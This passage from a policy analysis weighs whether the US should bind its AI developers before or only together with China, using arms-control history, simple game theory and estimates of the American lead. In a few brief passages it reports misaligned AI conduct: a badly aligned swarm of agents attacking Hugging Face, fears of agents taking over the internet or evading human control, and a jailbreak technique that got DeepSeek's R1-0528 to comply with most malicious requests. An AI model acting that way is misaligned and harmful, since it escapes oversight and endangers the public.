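Osgood also wanted the concessions to be unexpected and to span different areas, such as science, trade and weapons. President Kennedy's 1963 halt to nuclear tests in the atmosphere is the best-known example of this approach.

Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that Osgood had expanded his rules to ten conditions by 1980, with much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first. She also cites an objection by Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, that the method does not ensure that a rival who behaves well over small matters will do so over large ones, and that the temptation to cheat grows as the stakes rise with each round.

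Binding limits fit Osgood's method awkwardly, because its first step must be reversible and a developer can't drop a binding limit. A law with an expiry date would meet both requirements, since no company could leave early and the government could choose not to renew it. The surprise that the method calls for is harder to arrange, because Congress usually debates a bill in public for months.

### An AI version

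Nobody has proposed the following plan. It combines limits that others have suggested, with invented dates, to show how the method would work.

- **1 May 2027.** The president signs a law that will run for one year and announces it as a first step. He invites China to put a matching rule on its leading developers by 1 April 2028.
- **1 July 2027.** The law takes effect. American developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must wait 60 days before using it for capabilities research. Inspectors check each wait and publish its dates. The US also gives China a list of its largest AI data centres.
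- **1 April 2028.** Washington decides whether China has matched the step.
- **1 July 2028.** If China has, the wait rises to 90 days and no American company may spend more than 40 per cent of its computing power on capabilities research. Washington invites China to match that too. If China has done nothing, the law has expired and American companies may work as they did before.

*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the two countries exchange information such as the list of data centres in the example, which the US shares first, along with updates on their companies' internal AI capabilities. The exchange would be a step towards verification and would help each country judge how close the other was to dangerous AI.

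A company that trained three frontier models during the year would have to keep its newest model out of capabilities research for 180 days in total, though it could use its older models throughout. Lifland estimated that a similar wait would cause a delay of about two months. Whether the US could accept such a delay depends on the size of its lead.

Washington would need to decide beforehand what counts as a match. Beijing might prefer to hold back its most capable open-weight models, for example, and Osgood would have allowed a different kind of concession. The threshold might need to change too, because Chinese companies have far less computing power and might train few models above 10²⁶ operations. Models might also change so much within the year that a 60-day wait would no longer matter by July 2028.

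China would mostly learn from a waiting period that Americans take the risk seriously. The United States could also address containment by following Osgood's advice to vary the concessions, for example by promising no new chip restrictions during the same 12 months. Amodei, who wants stronger export controls, would presumably object. Sheehan objects to trading safety for chips, but freezing chip restrictions without asking for anything in return would not quite be a trade.

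### What a Chinese law would tell Americans

The same argument also applies to China. Chinese leaders often call for AI to stay under human control, but at the end of 2025 none of the leading Chinese companies had published a policy for managing catastrophic risks. Beijing has the power to require one, since it already makes companies test their models extensively for banned political content. If it passed a binding law at least as strong as California's SB 53, American officials would have better reason to believe its appeals for cooperation.

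This is plausible, but it works less well in reverse. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reported that Chinese experts saw containment of China behind both sides of the American debate about slowing down AI. SB 53 had by then been in force for more than eight months. The experts were discussing speeches, and a federal limit might impress them more than a disclosure law from a single state. Still, a law about as strong as SB 53 has evidently not been enough to dispel their suspicion.

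The two sides also have different doubts. A Chinese safety law would directly address the suspicion among some Americans that China's talk of safety is empty, but an American law would not settle the Chinese question of whether the United States is trying to contain China.

China's existing rules are a warning that limits on a country's own developers may not persuade a rival that it is sincere. According to Sheehan, China has built the world's most extensive AI regulations over the past four years, including mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. A Chinese official could fairly say that China bound its developers first. Yet Bessent assumed in September that the Chinese would never pause. The early rules were meant to protect the party's control of information, so they gave him little reason to think otherwise.

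### If China gives nothing back

China may benefit from US limits without reciprocating. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons is not a template for safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development, because Beijing is far less likely to accept them. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and they want the US to be ready to threaten China's trade. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose even a mutual agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*.

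One reply is that the US would gain from its own restraint anyway. Patell and Guest similarly argue that reassuring rivals is not an undue concession, because the US would benefit from a lower risk of war. At times during the Cold War, the US gave up some ability to win a nuclear war to make one less likely. The benefit of limiting developers would be fewer accidents with American models. But Patell and Guest are describing a country that gives up only the option of destroying its rivals, while by limiting developers the US would also give up some progress.

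*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules have too small an effect on the race to matter. If so, the US can bind its own developers first with little risk to its position. But an insincere government could do the same, so Beijing would learn little about US sincerity from it.

Another problem with going first is that the more China values American restraint, the less reason it has to offer anything in return for what it is already getting. The expiry date in the example addresses this problem, because China would have to act by April 2028 to keep the benefit. But after that date, American restraint would be conditional on China's actions.

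### If Americans do it for their own reasons

Congress would probably pass a limit because American voters and officials were worried about AI, with little thought for China. The law would therefore be stronger evidence that Americans believe the risk is real than one passed to impress Beijing.

Other domestic motives would undermine the signal. Large companies might support a limit to keep out smaller competitors, or politicians might want to protect jobs. Congress could make its purpose clearer by tying the limit to specific dangers, such as models that evade human control, and by placing the heaviest burden on the largest American developers.

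Beijing would learn little from any of that about American policy toward China. Just Security and Tech Policy Press propose a law that would also make Chinese models pass American tests. That might be sensible for safety, but Chinese companies could easily see it as a trade barrier.

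## The case for slowing down only if China does too

Many people who want AI development to slow down think Washington should bind American developers only if Beijing binds its own. They expect Chinese companies to use a US-only pause to catch up, which would leave the world facing much the same danger from developers that Washington has less influence over. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into such a pause.

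### Anthropic's June report and the employees' letter

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made this case in *When AI builds itself*, a report Anthropic published in June 2026. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark concede that lines of code overstate the real productivity gain. They worry that with recursive self-improvement, small flaws will compound from one generation of models to the next until people lose control.

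Favaro and Clark think an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that one which lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. So their offer is conditional. They write that if developers could check that others had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier did the same. Several well-funded companies in several countries would all have to stop on the same terms. One company could pause immediately, but they think this would mostly change who is in front.

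They also expect a pause to be harder to police than a missile treaty. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips have many ordinary uses, and whoever carried on in secret could take the lead. Anthropic promised to help build the missing verification systems, but it did not say what it would do if nobody managed to build them.

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed. According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, the letter is one sentence long.

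The letter's signatories want the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever becomes necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported. That is less than a pause, which people sometimes say the letter calls for. People who disagree about when to slow down could therefore all sign it. For the same reason, a reader in Beijing can't learn from the letter what would make any of these companies stop.

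Some signatories went further. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. IFP, a Washington think tank, responded to the letter by recommending, among other things, that government use the official dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

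### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he had come to support slowing down. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he saw little use for the extra time. He thought models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would reveal little. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The July attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He thought a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

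His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

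Only the third step depends on China. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

His post of 6 December, which International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes at length, is about a full pause. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes, we should do it". He put the chances of such a pause at "very low", especially of one lasting long, and added that "we should try".

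A week earlier, Amodei had called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The low odds fit with "infeasible", but it is hard to call a pause undesirable if he would join it. In November he may have meant a pause without China, since one of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

He thinks a "global slowdown" is more realistic than a pause. Democracies would regulate their developers strongly. Export controls, action against distillation and better security at AI companies would hold China back enough to let democracies slow down. China would also slow itself a little, because AI threatens the Communist Party's control, and the two sides would negotiate some restraint over matters such as incident hotlines and the worst military uses.

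In this scenario, American restraint depends on China falling behind, and hardly at all on China agreeing to anything. Amodei's reasoning is consistent, since a country risks less by slowing down if its rival is further behind, but his argument relies on containment to reduce that risk.

### The choice as a game

A simple game shows why people who share the same fears can disagree about slowing down first. The United States and China each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for each country.

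| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 3 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Both countries do best if both slow down. The worst outcome for either is to slow down alone, because it loses ground to the other and the danger remains.

Let *p* be Washington's estimate of the chance that China slows. If the US slows, its expected payoff is 3 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or 3*p*. If it races, its expected payoff is 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing is at least as good as racing when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, or when *p* is at least one half. If Washington puts the chance at 70 per cent, slowing is worth 2.1 and racing 1.7. At 30 per cent, slowing is worth 0.9 and racing 1.3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side is willing to cooperate once it is sure enough that the other will.

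Now suppose that racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2. Slowing is still worth 3*p*, but racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is better by 1 even if Washington is certain that China will slow down. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Axios had in mind for the AI companies.

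The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a country would gain by racing alone. It would gain a lot if a lead in AI brings lasting military dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that Americans would still control it. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if anybody built it soon, so they see nothing to gain from racing alone.

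A conditional agreement can help even when the prize is 4, because it lowers what a country can expect to gain by cheating. Suppose both countries agree to slow down, and each will resume racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gets 4 if it escapes notice and 1, as in an open race, if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is *q*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*q* on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating gains a country nothing once *q* reaches one third.

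This is why supporters of a conditional slowdown emphasize verification so heavily. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that the right tools would let both countries pace AI without naively trusting each other. But a country that cheats must be caught in time. If late discovery leaves it with a lead worth 2.5 instead of 1, the chance of catching it must be at least two thirds.

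### How to write the condition down

A promise to slow down "if China does" leaves nearly all of its terms undefined. China might pass a law that it doesn't enforce, or limit one company and not another, and Washington could then choose whether to say the condition had been met. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges. A full commitment also needs to define the matching act and set a date for it.

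Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted such a commitment article by article. It would take effect between the United States and China first, with other countries joining later.

| Part | What it must settle | The draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When the duty to slow down begins | When the agreement enters into force |
| Matching act | What the other side must do | Ban the same training runs, above the same threshold |
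| Proof | How each side knows | American and Chinese inspectors at the sites; a register of large groups of chips |
| Deadline | By when | 120 days to declare the chips, then an update at least every 90 days |
| Exit | When the limits can end | After years of proven success in alignment research, among other suggested conditions |

The core of the draft is a set of compute caps. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must first hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total operations. On-site inspectors from both countries must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. Runs below 10²² need no permission. Developers can keep using models trained before the agreement, but cannot use more than 10²³ operations to train one further.

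These limits are severe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the ceiling. California's SB 53 applies its rules only above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

The draft would affect small users little, because it lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside the monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so using them to cheat would be slow.

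The compute caps alone would not limit capabilities for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap would, after three years, produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation when the cap was set. They would therefore also ban research into more capable general models and allow monitored runs to use only approved techniques. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

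The draft goes further than Amodei's plan towards answering Chinese fears of containment. The US and China would sit as equals on the council that runs the agreement. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, and a Chinese inspector could block an American training run. The draft's export controls mainly target countries that don't join the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the American lead, which is probably why it appeals so little to people who support a slowdown as a way for the US to stay ahead safely.

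The proposal is less specific about how the limits would end. They would last until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades, and leaders would have to decide on the tests for lifting them. Since the council acts only by consensus, either government could presumably refuse to declare the danger over. A country that thought it was close to solving alignment might not want to give its rival that veto.

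The draft also dates from November 2025, and it focuses on training because it assumes that nobody had yet trained a model that was dangerous merely to run. Scher and colleagues note that once a model can do a substantial part of AI research by itself, an agreement must also restrict running models, which requires more intrusive inspection. Anthropic's figures from June suggest that developers are close to this point or may have already passed it.

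In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. The agency and its members would agree limits on computation, which would then have legal force in each member country. To encourage countries to join, members would restrict the sale of advanced chips to those that refused. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and his co-authors called in July 2026 for a "verified slowdown" between the US and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose everything except their model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that outsiders can check on them.

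### Safety in parallel

Sheehan would drop the condition because he thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. Under his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel," the two countries would exchange information while each worked on its own safety.

Sheehan thinks the most useful thing to share is how to test models for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering pathogens or evading human control. Knowing how to test for an ability can come close to knowing how to build it, so he proposes roughly weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Officials could handle the sensitive material, and researchers outside government could discuss the rest.

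Much of this safety work is worth doing even if China doesn't do the same. A test that catches an American model designing a pathogen protects Americans whether or not any Chinese company runs the same test. But the value of slowing down depends heavily on what China does, so parallel safety work can't replace an agreement to slow down.

It might still make one easier. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it is racing recklessly. Better information could raise Washington's estimate of *p*, the chance that China would slow down too. That would matter a great deal if the payoff from racing alone is 2, but not at all if it is 4. Sheehan says his approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

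### An offer that China is expected to refuse

A conditional offer is safe for the country that makes it, which limits how much it can prove about that country's sincerity. Even an American government that privately thought the danger was invented might make one. Suppose a mutual slowdown would cost its companies $100 billion. If the government saw a 2 per cent chance that China would accept, the expected cost of offering would be only $2 billion, and it might accept that to look responsible and blame Beijing for the race. At a 50 per cent chance, the expected cost would be $50 billion, and the same government would probably keep quiet.

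The less likely China is to accept an offer to slow down together, the less it can learn from the offer about whether the developer making it is sincere. Amodei thinks a global pause is very unlikely, so his willingness to join one is weak evidence of what he believes, though he may be entirely sincere. The steps Anthropic has taken without waiting for China, such as delaying its next model, are better evidence.

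Chinese readers have noticed how little Anthropic gives up by making the offer. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before its June report. Anthropic's other writing on China also makes the offer less convincing. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, it described the main task for America and its allies as not squandering their advantage or making it easier for the Communist Party to catch up.

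Beijing can also judge an offer by its terms. China would be more likely to accept a fixed ceiling that both countries could reach, or a promise to relax particular chip controls once inspectors were in place, so an insincere American government would take a greater risk by proposing either. Sheehan's rule against trading safety for chips would exclude the promise on chip controls.

Congress could make the offer more credible by passing the limit in advance. The law would specify what China must do for the limit to take effect, and an agreed panel would decide whether China had done it. American companies would still be free to race until then, but a president who had expected China to refuse could not withdraw the offer because it accepted. The government could also buy inspection equipment now that would be useless without a deal.

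China can easily test whether a US offer to slow down together is sincere by accepting it. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its intermediate-range missiles. Many observers thought he had designed the offer to be refused, and Moscow refused it. Six years later Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a similar bargain, and the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated the missiles on both sides.

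## The competitiveness objection and what limits would cost

Opponents of binding limits say that the United States would lose its lead in AI to China, making the world more dangerous. In September 2026 this was the Trump administration's main answer to US AI companies. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google had joined Amodei in supporting a coordinated slowdown. The next day Trump told reporters that people were raising "things that won't happen", and repeated that "whoever wins AI wins".

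Whether the objection is right depends largely on how big the American lead is and how much of it a particular limit would use up.

### Why opponents think the US can't slow down

Unlike people who want to slow AI down, Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks America's "biggest risk" is China getting ahead, as he said in June (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). His remark in September that the US can't pause because the Chinese won't follows from this view, since the US would be giving up its lead for very little safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson also said in September that the US would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report that Qi cites.

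Bessent does not deny that AI is risky. In *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, Pringle (2026) quotes him blaming OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face and refusing to give AI companies a "liability shield". He said the companies must take responsibility for themselves and "can slow down any time they want to". This is hard to reconcile with his warning about China, because a voluntary slowdown would shrink the US lead just as fast as a required one.

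The administration has been more open to testing. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it had flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down, but that Bessent was willing to discuss "shared risks" with China. By November he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials who hold the objection can therefore accept rules for inspecting AI development if the rules don't slow it much.

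White House adviser David Sacks questions the motives of people who warn about AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening politicians into passing rules that would burden smaller rivals. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a widely shared warning that AI could end the world. Sacks and others said that Coxon had coordinated with non-profit groups that want government controls, and Coxon replied that he had acted on his own. These accusations don't change how much of its lead the US would lose by slowing down, but they make American sincerity harder to establish, because anyone in Beijing who thinks the warnings are a commercial trick can quote a White House adviser who agrees.

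Anthropic supports binding limits, but it also argues strongly that losing the lead would be dangerous. Its *2028* (2026) compares a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead with one in which China is roughly even. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this need. A government could also start using a new military ability within weeks of a model acquiring it. If a Chinese company had been the first to build a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the Communist Party could have used it to find and combine software flaws in American infrastructure.

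The paper also gives evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but at least the CAISI figures did not come from Anthropic.

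Anthropic, however, draws a different conclusion than Bessent does. It fears that a close race would lead companies to skip safety work and make governments reluctant to regulate, so it wants a larger lead partly so that both can be cautious without falling behind.

### How far ahead the US is

Estimates of the American lead range from three months to about two years, mostly because they measure different things.

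In April 2026 Bessent said that American AI was three to six months ahead, but he dismissed a suggestion that China was catching up rapidly (The Star, *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, 2026). In May Anthropic said the lead was "at least several months" and noted that such estimates were uncertain.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combines many test results into a single scale, then counts the months between an American model first reaching a given level and a Chinese model matching it. This estimate is a better basis for a calculation than an official's remark, but a three-year average may not describe the gap today.

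CAISI runs its own tests instead of relying on scores that companies report. In September 2025 it found that the best American model it had tested solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. That comparison helps somebody choosing a model, but it doesn't show how long DeepSeek would need to catch up.

Gaps in test scores can also shrink for reasons largely unrelated to China catching up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. But when two models both get nearly everything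 right, an exam can't show whether one is much better at harder work. These figures probably overstate how far China caught up, and they are nearly two years old.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. American developers have stronger models in-house, and Anthropic reports that Chinese companies now tend to keep their best models proprietary. The gap in research could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between public models.

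Measured in computing power, the lead looks much bigger. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander put the total American advantage at about tenfold, which he considered equivalent to one or two years. His conversion implies that the computing power behind the best models grows tenfold every one to two years. If the US has *R* times as much computing power as China, its lead is then:

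lead = log₁₀ *R* × (1 to 2 years)

The lead is one to two years for *R* = 10, where the logarithm is 1, and roughly four to seven months for *R* = 2, where the logarithm is about 0.3.

Estimates of *R* also differ. Alexander reports projections by IFP, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The US would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington approved the advanced chip sales it was then considering. Anthropic cites a study that gives the US about 11 times China's computing power if it tightens its restrictions. It also cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The Huawei comparison understates China's computing power because Chinese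 developers also use Nvidia chips that they buy, smuggle or rent abroad.

The formula would give a seven-month lead if the US had only two to four times as much computing power as China. If the true ratio is nearer ten, Chinese developers are doing much better than expected for the chips they have. Abiri attributes this to cheaper methods, open publication of research and experts moving between companies. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million training a model that matched one of OpenAI's, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though DeepSeek's overall costs were probably much higher. Anthropic acknowledges the talent of Chinese researchers but gives more weight to distillation and evasion of the chip controls. It cites press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips and that Alibaba and ByteDance use data centres in Southeast Asia.

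### A seven-month lead at half speed

A simple calculation shows how quickly a limit could use up the lead. Suppose that the US is *L* months ahead, meaning that China at its normal speed would need *L* months to reach today's American level. A limit then cuts American progress to a fraction *a* of its normal speed, while Chinese progress continues at a fraction *c*. Each month the gap closes by *c* − *a* months, so China draws level after:

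*T* = *L* / (*c* − *a*)

If the American lead is seven months, Epoch AI's average, and American progress slows to half speed while Chinese progress continues at full speed, the lead lasts *T* = 7 / (1 − 0.5) = 14 months. If Chinese progress also slows to three quarters of its normal speed, because it partly follows American models, the lead lasts *T* = 7 / (0.75 − 0.5) = 28 months.

The table gives the same calculation for both ends of Bessent's range and for the lower end of Anthropic's target.

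| American lead at the start | China level after, at full speed | China level after, at three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Bessent, low) | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months (Bessent, high) | 12 months | 24 months |
| 7 months (Epoch AI average) | 14 months | 28 months |
| 12 months (Anthropic's target, low) | 24 months | 48 months |

A temporary limit would reduce the US lead by less. A year at half speed would cut the lead by six months if China continued at full speed, or by three months if China slowed to three-quarters speed. A seven-month lead would shrink to one month in the first case and four months in the second. If the lead were only three months, Bessent's lowest figure, the US would end the year three months behind in the first case and level with China in the second.

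The calculation assumes that progress is steady, and it could be wrong in either direction. If AI speeds up AI research, a few months could soon matter much more than they do now, and the table would understate the harm of losing them. But China may slow down as it gets closer. Abiri cites research arguing that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it, so China might draw level with the US without overtaking it.

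### Whether China would slow down too

The difference between 14 and 28 months comes from how much China relies on American models. Let *d* be the share of China's progress that comes from following them. If American progress falls to half speed, that share of Chinese progress also slows by half, while the rest continues at full speed. For *d* = 0.5, China's speed is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, as in the example. China would then need 14 / (1 − *d*) months to catch up. That is 17.5 months if it gets a fifth of its progress from American models, and 70 months if it gets four fifths.

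Chinese developers depend on American models most directly through distillation, in which they train their own models on an American model's answers. This gives them good training material without paying experts to write it. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have done this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. A former ByteDance researcher described distillation as a shortcut that lets Chinese companies avoid building their own supply of data.

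Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese firms distil closed American models (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). In July he had said that the US could sanction companies for doing so (Semafor, *US could sanction top Chinese AI models*, 2026).

This weakens Bessent's own objection to a pause. The more China's progress depends on copying American models through distillation, the less it could gain on the US while American companies slowed down. If distillation matters little, the objection is stronger, but stopping distillation would do less to protect the US lead.

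Nobody has a good estimate of *d*. Much of the evidence comes from American companies and officials who want to act against Chinese firms, and it shows that distillation happens but not how much it contributes. *America First* treats it as certain that Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot AI released in 2026, borrows something from American models. It also credits Chinese developers with several techniques that American companies have since adopted. The US might therefore be able to slow down alone and keep its lead, as the paper suggests, but this is too uncertain for a government to rely on.

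The suggestion also works better for some limits than others. If American companies delay releases, Chinese developers immediately have less to copy. A limit on internal research would take longer to affect them, since they could keep learning from models already public. Restricting only releases would protect the lead better, though it would do little about the risk of losing control of AI systems inside the companies.

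Blocking distillation would protect the lead differently. If half of China's progress came from American models and Washington managed to cut off that source completely, China would move at half speed whatever the US did. American developers could then also go at half speed and stay seven months ahead indefinitely. This is roughly the logic behind Amodei's "global slowdown".

### Audits cost days, caps cost months

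Some rules would affect the race much less than others, though opponents often talk about "regulation" as though they were all alike. Alexander estimated that testing and reporting under laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act would add little to a developer's costs. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar tests, had annual budgets that he put at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work and expected OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost.

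People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would matter more, and suggested 1 per cent in total. Alexander added perhaps another 1 per cent for outside audits and chip-location tracking, which he expected safety campaigners to ask for next. An American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large. By the formula above, a 2 per cent increase in cost would shorten the American lead by three to six days.

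He also considered what would happen if he was wrong by a factor of ten and there were ten such rules. If each added 10 per cent to the cost of training, together they would multiply it by about 2.6, which is equivalent to losing five to ten months and could use up the whole lead. His conclusion therefore holds only while the rules are light, and he accepts that much stronger ones could one day slow American AI substantially.

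A real cap is meant to slow development, so it is bound to set developers back more. In Larsen and Dean's example, their plan would reduce the share of computing power used for capabilities research from 64 to 15 per cent. Applying the same formula to this more than fourfold cut gives a rough estimate of eight to 15 months' delay, close to their own estimate of one year.

Developers can take voluntary steps without losing much progress. In December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's decision to put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, and their median estimate was that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The delay affects one stage of training at one company, which is continuing its smaller-scale research. Anthropic can probably recover some of the lost time by using what it learns to improve the run, and its rivals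 have not stopped.

The next table compares these delays with a seven-month lead. The figures are rough because each estimate measures progress towards a different point, and they assume China does not slow down.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, reporting and audits that add 2 per cent to training costs | 3 to 6 days | 1 to 3 per cent |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2 to 3 days | About 1 per cent |
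| A 60- to 90-day wait before using new models for capabilities research | About 2 months | Nearly 30 per cent |
| A 15 per cent ceiling on computing power for capabilities research | About 1 year | More than all of it |

If half of China's progress depends on American models, the last two measures would shrink the US lead by about half as much. Even the 15 per cent ceiling would then leave the US slightly ahead.

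Some safety rules might help preserve the lead. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their model weights, and better security against a runaway model also makes the model harder for Chinese spies to steal. Alexander thinks light rules could also prevent harsher ones, since governments tend to overreact after a disaster. For these reasons, he thinks it is too early to say whether safety rules would slow the US or help it relative to China.

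Chip sales could reduce the American lead far more than audits would. By the same formula, cutting the American advantage in computing power from tenfold to twofold would eventually shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. Alexander notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, have supported selling more chips to China. Someone who thinks a few days of extra testing would endanger the lead should find those sales much more alarming. Sacks could reply that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but Alexander doubts this because he expects China to develop its own chips regardless of what it can buy.

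### Deregulation as a security policy

Abiri goes further and disputes the idea that removing safety rules makes a country more secure. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed can produce a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hurried development takes away.

He thinks the first is false because AI spreads quickly. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China, yet the gap in test scores almost disappeared. If a rival can match any new model within months, a country that gives up safety rules gets a temporary benefit and keeps the risks.

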